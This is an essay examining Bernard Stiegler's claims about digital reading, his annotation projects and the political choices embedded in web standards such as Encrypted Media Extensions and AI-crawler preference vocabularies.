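Stiegler gave no data for his opening claim that society had become "profoundly regressive". All six footnotes in the English version cite Ong's book or Wolf's. He also relied on *The Shallows*, in which the American writer Nicholas Carr argues that the internet is damaging people's ability to concentrate, but the evidence Stiegler took from it was Carr's account of his own mind. Neuroscientists widely accept that learning to read changes the brain, but this does not show that reading on screens undoes the change.

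Many experiments have since compared reading on paper and on screens. *Decoding digital reading* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2026) combined 56 studies in a network meta-analysis, a method that can rank several options even when no single study has tested them all. Paper ranked first for comprehension, followed by tablets, e-readers, computers and smartphones. When readers had to scroll, the advantage of paper was between 0.35 and 0.48 in Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average paper reader would do better than roughly 64 to 68 per cent of screen readers. When readers did not have to scroll, the gap was between 0.03 and 0.12, and the researchers found no reliable difference.

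This partly supports Stiegler. He said that the material a text is written on affects what readers can do with it, and that writing helps because they can see the whole text at once. Scrolling lets them see less of it, which may be why it hurts comprehension. But if the disadvantage nearly disappears on a screen with fixed pages, digital technology itself is not the cause. The results for children are also less alarming than his remarks about younger generations suggest. Panda, Tekok-Kilic and Curtin's *Children's reading outcomes in digital and print mediums* reviewed studies across a range of ages and languages, and most of those studies found no difference between print and digital.

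Stiegler was more concerned with habits that form over years than with a single sitting. The closest evidence comes from *Do New Forms of Reading Pay Off* (Altamura, Vargas and Salmerón, 2023), which examined whether people who read more on screens for pleasure also understand texts better. Across almost 470,000 participants, the correlation was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The association is much stronger for print. Leisure reading on screens therefore seems to bring little of the benefit that people associate with books, though a correlation cannot establish the cause. The correlation is still slightly positive, whereas we would expect a negative one from Stiegler's talk of destruction.

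Comprehension scores cannot show whether a digital circuit in the brain has erased an older one. They do suggest that any harm is modest and that designers and teachers can reduce it. This is more consistent with Stiegler's account of the pharmakon than with his alarm.

Stiegler's claim about neuromarketing, the use of brain research to sell products, is weaker. He said it could already appeal directly to automatic responses in the lower layers of the brain and bypass the networks that education has formed in the neocortex. He cited no study and gave no reason to think that measuring how a brain responds to an advertisement makes it possible to bypass a person's education. He could have dropped the claim, since a company can steer people by profiling their clicks without any brain research.

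### Was Stiegler too certain?

Some of Stiegler's admirers have criticized his use of evidence more generally. Moore, who had worked with him, wrote *Crediting Stiegler* for a special issue of *Philosophy Today* and quotes another contributor, David-François Sebbah, on the "almost oracular tone" of the later books. Stiegler worked patiently through Husserl and Heidegger in the early volumes of *Technics and Time*, but in his later political writing he moved quickly between many sources, without the close reading or empirical evidence that his catastrophic diagnoses needed. A third contributor, Jean-Hugues Barthélémy, dates the decline to around 2010 and says that Stiegler kept coining words without developing them into concepts, often promising to explain them in books that never appeared.

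The Lyon lecture dates from this period and has some of these faults. It gives Hegel, Freud and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio a sentence or less each. The charge is especially damaging because Stiegler accused digital capitalism of blind certainty and praised openness to the unexpected.

Moore replies with Stiegler's own theory of exhaustion, which holds that people under too much pressure cling to what they already believe, because giving it up would mean losing the identity they have left. Stiegler often used the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's example of the alcoholic who experiences drinking as part of who he is. Moore suggests that Stiegler, tired and losing confidence in his own contribution, held on to his certainties in the same way. Moore says this did not make Stiegler wrong, but that readers who want to keep the ideas useful will have to give up some of those certainties.

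This is a humane explanation of the tone, and it may be true. But it does not supply the missing evidence, and an opponent could use it to dismiss anyone's convictions, including correct ones. Moore's advice to readers is more useful. The argument about taking knowledge back in does not depend on the claim that civilisation is regressing, and teachers can test it case by case.

### From the automatic society to ChatGPT

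In the French text, Stiegler went further than in the English, warning that without a new politics of knowledge, an "automatic society" would replace political society. He reused the phrase as the title of a 2015 book, *La Société automatique*. As an example of what Stiegler feared, Moore describes algorithms that reject insurance claims based on crude categories and incomplete data. The staff who run such a system may not understand it, so they cannot defend its decisions or change them.

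Stiegler died before ChatGPT was released, and in 2023 Ross asked how his theory of memory applies to it. Anne Alombert and Giuseppe Longo had pointed out that ChatGPT gives different answers to the same request because its programmers have added randomness. Ross contrasts this with a person who hears something new when playing a record a second time because the first playing has changed their memory. He also rejects the philosopher Yuk Hui's view that such systems reach a kind of reflective thinking by feeding results back into their own operation. For Ross, this feedback is unrelated to the circuit of primary, secondary and tertiary retention, because the machine receives data in a format fixed in advance and has no expectations of its own that the data could contradict.

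The contrast is less sharp than Ross makes it. During training, the same passage can affect a language model differently the second time, because what the model processed in between has altered it. Ross's point about expectation and desire is harder to answer, but it concerns what the machine lacks, whereas Stiegler's question in Lyon was about the people who use it. A student who hands in a ChatGPT essay unread has been short-circuited, whether or not the program thinks, while one who argues with the essay and rewrites it has taken something back into their own thinking.

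Chatonsky and Citton (2026), in *The Fourth Memory*, think generative AI requires a new category. They begin with the clicks and viewing times that platforms collect. They call these quaternary retentions because such data record people's attention to existing records. AI systems combine this data with huge stores of text, sound and images, and generate new documents that resemble the old ones. In August 2023, for instance, a music producer released a remix in which a clone of the Belgian singer Angèle's voice performed a song she had never sung. Angèle then mimed to it in her own video.

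Stiegler already counted the clicks as grammatisation, and Chatonsky and Citton concede that in practice nobody can now tell the third kind of retention apart from the fourth. The synthetic song is a harder case for his theory. The transcript of the Lyon lecture preserves something Stiegler said to an audience, but a language model can produce an equally plausible transcript of a lecture he never gave.

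## Do web standards contain political choices about knowledge?

Stiegler wanted the engineers in Lyon to do more than support better schools. Because the web "could be otherwise", he looked to the W3C to uphold a philosophy of the web's purpose. He pointed out that publishing on the web also produces metadata, data that describe other data, such as a tag on a photograph or the date of a comment. He thought the languages used for metadata change how people make statements and how those statements accumulate into a body of knowledge. He therefore asked philosophical engineers to ensure that the technical layer does not bypass people and institutions, and to combine the social web with the semantic web.

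Stiegler did not analyse any web standard, and the only one he named was HTML5, in brackets and without comment. We have to add some steps to his lecture to conclude that web standards contain political choices about knowledge. On his account, people acquire knowledge partly through the records they can make, consult and correct. A standard fixes what a record can contain, so that different programs can exchange it. Its designers could have chosen differently, which would have given different people the power to define, contradict or reuse what others publish. That makes the choice political, even if the designers think of it as engineering.

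In its modest form, the thesis is that web standards make some ways of recording and comparing knowledge easy and others laborious. It could also mean that standards decide what a society can know, but that is too strong, since people can write whatever they like on an ordinary web page.

### Two readings of one scene

Abbas Kiarostami's film *Through the Olive Trees* (1994) ends with a long shot of a young man, Hossein, following Tahereh, the woman he wants to marry, across a field. He runs back after she answers him, but the camera is too far away for us to hear what she says. Suppose one viewer, Ana, thinks Tahereh has said yes, because the music is cheerful. Another, Karim, thinks she has said no, because she has ignored Hossein for the whole film.

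One format might allow only a single agreed fact, such as "Tahereh accepts Hossein". An editor has to choose which fact to record, and later readers see it without learning that anyone disagreed. A search engine can answer the question in one line, and a program can combine the fact with others to infer that the couple are engaged.

Another format might store each interpretation separately, with its author, its date, the part of the film it concerns and a link to any interpretation it responds to. Later readers can follow the argument and add to it. A search engine can find scenes that viewers interpret differently, or show how opinion changed after a restoration. A program can infer only that Ana believes the couple are engaged, not that they are, because treating both interpretations as facts would produce a contradiction.

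The single fact is better for the film's running time, and the signed interpretations are better for its ending. But a company could use the signatures to profile Ana and Karim.

The semantic web's basic language, RDF, can express either format, so the choice lies in the vocabularies people build with it. The web annotation standard that the W3C adopted in 2017 is a small example of the modest thesis. It has places for an author and a date, and a list of purposes that includes "questioning" and "replying" but not agreeing or disagreeing. Communities can add purposes, but unless they do, Karim's record shows that he is replying to Ana, and a program has to interpret his prose to find out that he disagrees.

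### A reading station for the national library

The annotation project that Stiegler began with Giffard in 1989 grew out of plans for the new national library, which President François Mitterrand had announced in July 1988. The library's planners proposed a computer station where scholars could read and work on digitised books. According to *Du Poste de Lecture Assistée par Ordinateur (P.L.A.O.) au schéma numérique* (Dumas Primbault, 2025), Stiegler chaired the working group and was one of nine "great readers" who tested existing software and reported on how they used it. His report divided scholarly reading into six operations: annotation, commentary, extraction, searching, correlation and documentation. The library tested two prototypes and planned 250 to 300 stations, with a catalogue of 350,000 works by 1995.

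The designers had to decide how much of a reader's method the software should fix. In *Annotation, Navigation, Electronic Editions*, Stiegler (1991) discussed a prototype that let readers define their own types of annotation. He valued this freedom but saw that it could confuse beginners, who might, for example, create a separate type called "keyword" without realising that they could attach keywords to any passage already marked. He proposed several levels of formalisation. Some operations would be common to all readers, others would belong to a particular practice of reading, and the last level would depend entirely on the individual.

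Stiegler called standardisation "absolutely necessary", because without it great readers might produce annotations that nobody else could open or publish. But he also wanted "room for both the norm and for variability". A standard has to fix enough for readers to exchange their notes, but not so much that they all have to read in the same way. This is his most precise statement about standards, and it is more useful to a designer than anything he said in Lyon.

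The station never went into general use. Stiegler blamed political changes, but Dumas Primbault describes several causes. In 1994 the new library merged with the old Bibliothèque nationale, whose duties were to preserve its collections and give people access to them. Dumas Primbault also cites budget cuts and the internet, which made it less sensible to plan for readers who would always come to the building. The historian André Zysberg, who replaced Alain Giffard, declared that the institution was a library, not a research laboratory.

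The library abandoned the reading tools in 1994 and 1995. In 1997 it launched Gallica, a website for digitised documents that now holds more than ten million of them and receives almost 20 million visits a year. The computer scientist who helped build Gallica had not read the great readers' reports. Dumas Primbault also cites Gaëlle Béquet, who has studied the library's digital history and argues that the reading station favoured scholars over the wider public and marginalised librarians. So Stiegler's project also made a political choice about whose reading mattered. The library reversed that choice mainly through its budget and mission, without any dispute over a data format.

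### IRI's tools for disagreement

At IRI, Stiegler returned to annotation, this time for film and video. Puig and Sirven describe how the institute tried out Lignes de temps ("timelines"), a program for annotating films, at a Centre Pompidou exhibition on Kiarostami and the Spanish director Víctor Erice. The exhibition ran from September 2007 to January 2008. People could use the program to make what IRI's *Using Lignes de temps* calls *regards signés*, or signed views. Each presented the viewpoint of one film lover, such as a critic, director, teacher or pupil. Halpin reports that students later used the program on hundreds of hours of recorded seminars.

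Another tool, Polemic Tweet, let members of a conference audience mark their tweets as agreement (green), disagreement (red), a question (blue) or a reference (yellow). The software displayed the tweets in these colours and linked them to a video of the event. Huron, Isenberg and Fekete (2013) argued in *PolemicTweet* that annotating video by hand is boring and slow, while audiences were already producing comments that nobody used. Aviz, the research team that developed the tool with IRI, reports on its project page that the tool was used live at 27 events over a year.

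According to Halpin, IRI's most ambitious project of this kind was a social network that he designed with the philosopher Yuk Hui. It had no individual profile pages. People belonged to groups that shared files and wrote a wiki together, and the groups communicated through XMPP, an open messaging standard. Few people besides Stiegler's students used the network, but Halpin says it influenced later work on Messaging Layer Security, a standard for encrypting group conversations. He expected Facebook and Google to adopt that standard.

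Halpin explains that Stiegler wanted a "hermeneutic web", where people argue about interpretations, instead of a semantic web with fixed meanings. In the interview for the Lyon conference, Stiegler (2012) had been less hostile to the semantic web. He associated the social web with people indexing material together and the semantic web with bots that assist readers. If the two were combined, signed views would supply the material, and software would help people find and compare them.

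These projects show that designers can build a way to mark disagreement into a data format and that people will use it when an institution organises the activity, but not that anyone understood a film or lecture better as a result. Samuel Huron, who worked on Polemic Tweet at IRI, wrote in a commentary on Halpin's paper that he often wondered whether his code still respected the philosophical concept behind it, and that he had not been able to close the gap between the two. A designer could also have thought of a red label for disagreement without knowing about transindividuation.

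Stiegler's circle also relied on tools made by others. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Hypothes.is a story of playing with digital texts expandable confines* (2023) describes how groups he had brought together used Hypothes.is, a browser plug-in for annotating web pages, to stay in contact during the Covid lockdowns and after his death.

### The "negentropic web"

Stiegler (2016), in *Digital knowledge, obsessive computing, short-termism and need for a negentropic Web*, described the web he wanted in more general terms. He and his students practised "contributive categorization", studying Aristotle's account of categories while working out categories for real data. He wanted people outside universities to join such research, and communities of interpreters to certify the results through criticism.

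Stiegler contrasted this with computation that turns a "singularity", which defines itself, into a "particularity", which is defined by the set it belongs to. For example, a recommendation system might treat Ana as one more viewer of art films and lose what was unusual about her interpretation. A negentropic web would trace such differences and bring them to groups that could discuss them. Stiegler cited Wikipedia, where bots help human editors, as an example that already worked.

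Stiegler used "negentropy", or negative entropy, to mean the growth of diversity. He said the web was producing entropy in the sense of information theory too, and he complained that Google's treatment of language eliminates exceptions. In information theory, however, entropy measures how unpredictable messages are, so eliminating exceptions would lower it. His worry about uniformity is reasonable, but the term makes it harder to say what a designer should measure.

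Stiegler also said in this interview that he had worked with the W3C and that an "enormous lobby by Silicon Valley" had transformed the web's data formats to suit the data economy. He named no format, company or date. *The Crisis of Standardizing DRM* (Halpin, 2017) partly contradicts him, reporting that Berners-Lee and the W3C promoted the semantic web's formats themselves, while the browser companies considered them irrelevant. Schema.org, a vocabulary that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched in 2011 to help search engines interpret pages, fits Stiegler's description better, but the companies created it outside the W3C.

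### The vote on copy protection

A better-documented case is the W3C's decision on Encrypted Media Extensions (EME). Film companies use digital rights management (DRM), which encrypts a video so that only authorised devices can play it. Browsers had relied on plug-ins such as Adobe Flash to handle DRM. In 2012 Netflix proposed that web pages should communicate with DRM through the browser itself. Under EME, the page checks whether the browser supports a particular DRM system. A decryption module then requests a licence, and the page passes the request to a server. If the server grants the licence, the module receives a key and decrypts the film.

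The W3C moved the work to a separate group in 2013. It stressed in *Perspectives on Encrypted Media Extension Reaching First Public Working Draft* that it was standardising only the interface, not the modules. Outsiders cannot freely inspect those modules, which come from companies such as Google and Microsoft.

The W3C could have refused to standardise EME, approved it as it stood or attached conditions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, considered the project a sharp departure from the W3C's earlier work. It proposed a covenant in which members would promise not to sue people for investigating flaws in DRM systems. American law restricts breaking DRM, with only narrow exemptions for security research. The W3C could also have required browsers to ask users before switching on the DRM module.

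Halpin himself opposed EME. He worked for the W3C, wrote a Guardian article against EME in 2013, filed an objection and eventually resigned. Some of his arguments directly concern knowledge. Copyright law often lets people copy an extract for teaching or parody, but a decryption key cannot distinguish these uses from piracy. EME leaves subtitles unencrypted, but software that generates captions from a film's soundtrack cannot access the sound. A program that detects cuts to help people annotate a film would likewise be unable to access the images. Ana and Karim could still write about the last scene, but they could not analyse it with such a program.

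Berners-Lee approved EME in July 2017. The EFF triggered the first appeal against a director's decision in the W3C's history. In the vote, 108 members supported the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. Copyright and Technology's *W3C Approves Encrypted Media Extensions as Web Standard* (2017) dates the announcement of the final standard to September.

Each member had one vote, whatever its size, but the 185 that took part were only about 39 per cent of the membership. According to Halpin's preliminary count, which leaves out invited experts, browser and DRM companies made up 53 per cent of the working group and civil society 4 per cent. The group had no members from Africa or India.

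Berners-Lee defended the decision in W3C's *On EME in HTML5* (2017), pointing out that EME connects pages to DRM systems that already exist. He also argued that a browser could isolate the module and so limit the harm to users' privacy. ITIF, an American think tank, argued in *"Consumer Advocates" Oppose Web Standard That Would Improve Privacy and Convenience* (2017) that people would no longer have to download plug-ins. Halpin replied that websites share memory inside a browser, so a flaw in the module could expose more than one of them. He added that users could at least refuse to install a plug-in.

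The defenders were probably right that a refusal would not have removed DRM from the web, since Netflix was already using EME in 2013, four years before the final vote. But this does not justify rejecting the conditions. The W3C never held a formal vote on the covenant, and it rejected an objection that would have kept the module disabled until the user consented. In doing so, it made a political choice about who may examine software that millions of people run. Still, much of the danger to researchers came from American law, and Halpin himself concluded that the legal framework caused more of the controversy than the specification did.

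### Wikipedia and Facebook use the same standards

The main objection to the thesis is that the same standards can support sites that treat knowledge differently. Wikipedia and Facebook both use HTML, HTTP and URIs. Wikipedia publishes the history of its articles and lets anyone reuse the text, while Facebook keeps much of what people write behind a login and uses data about their behaviour to sell advertising. The difference seems to come from how each organisation earns its money and what the law allows.

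Stiegler partly agreed. In the 2016 interview he said that the web's success created a need for data centres, and so for investment, which "deeply modified" how the web worked. In *Social Autonomy and Heteronomy in the Age of ICT*, Lemmens (2015) interprets him as holding that the effects of digital networks depend largely on how people adopt them. Stiegler thought these networks were well suited to shared knowledge because people can annotate what they receive and send something back, but he also thought consumer capitalism had taken them over.

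A defender of the thesis can reply that the two sites differ most in areas the early standards did not cover. Those standards included a way to identify pages but not readers, and no common way to attach a note to somebody else's page or to move contacts and posts from one site to another. Facebook provided its own identities, comments and contact lists, and people who leave lose much of what they built there. Email standards, by contrast, cover the exchange of messages between providers, so someone who changes provider can still write to the same people.

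This reply is convincing about what users lose by leaving a platform, but a standard alone does not prevent that loss. Google's chat service once used the XMPP standard to exchange messages with other providers, but Google began to withdraw from the arrangement in 2013. In 2018 the W3C published ActivityPub, a standard for connecting separate social networks, yet most people stayed on the large platforms. A company that profits from keeping its users has little reason to adopt a standard that helps them leave.

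Law can give services a reason to share data, but it may need a standard to be effective. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people the right to receive the personal data they have provided to a service, in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format". They can have it sent directly to another service only where this is technically feasible. Business models and law therefore explain more of the difference between Wikipedia and Facebook than standards do, but standards affect how useful a legal right is in practice.

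### Who may train an AI model on a web page?

A dispute that began in 2025 shows the same mixture of law and technical vocabulary. Stiegler had died by then, so he did not apply his ideas to it himself. Since 1994 websites have used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, which pages to avoid. Site owners can use it to single out a crawler by name, but it gives them no general way to specify that a page may appear in search results but may not be used to train an AI model. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's protocols, set up a working group to create a vocabulary for such preferences.

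The boundaries between uses are difficult to draw. Search engines now write answers based on several articles, which a publisher may regard as AI and a search company may regard as search. If the vocabulary has one term covering both search results and generated answers, publishers have to accept the answers to stay in the results. If it has a very broad term for automated processing, a publisher who objects to AI companies may also turn away archives and translation tools.

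The group's charter excluded technical enforcement, so a crawler can ignore the preferences. But under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, publishers can forbid most text and data mining of their online material by saying so in a machine-readable way. They cannot forbid universities and libraries from mining lawfully accessed material for scientific research. Legislators have therefore decided whom publishers can refuse, while engineers decide how precisely publishers can express the refusal.

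Unlike IRI's signed views, a vocabulary of permissions and refusals does not identify whose article a generated answer came from, so the reader cannot go back and argue with the author. In 2025 Creative Commons, which publishes widely used copyright licences, proposed signals that would let publishers ask AI developers for credit in return for using their work.
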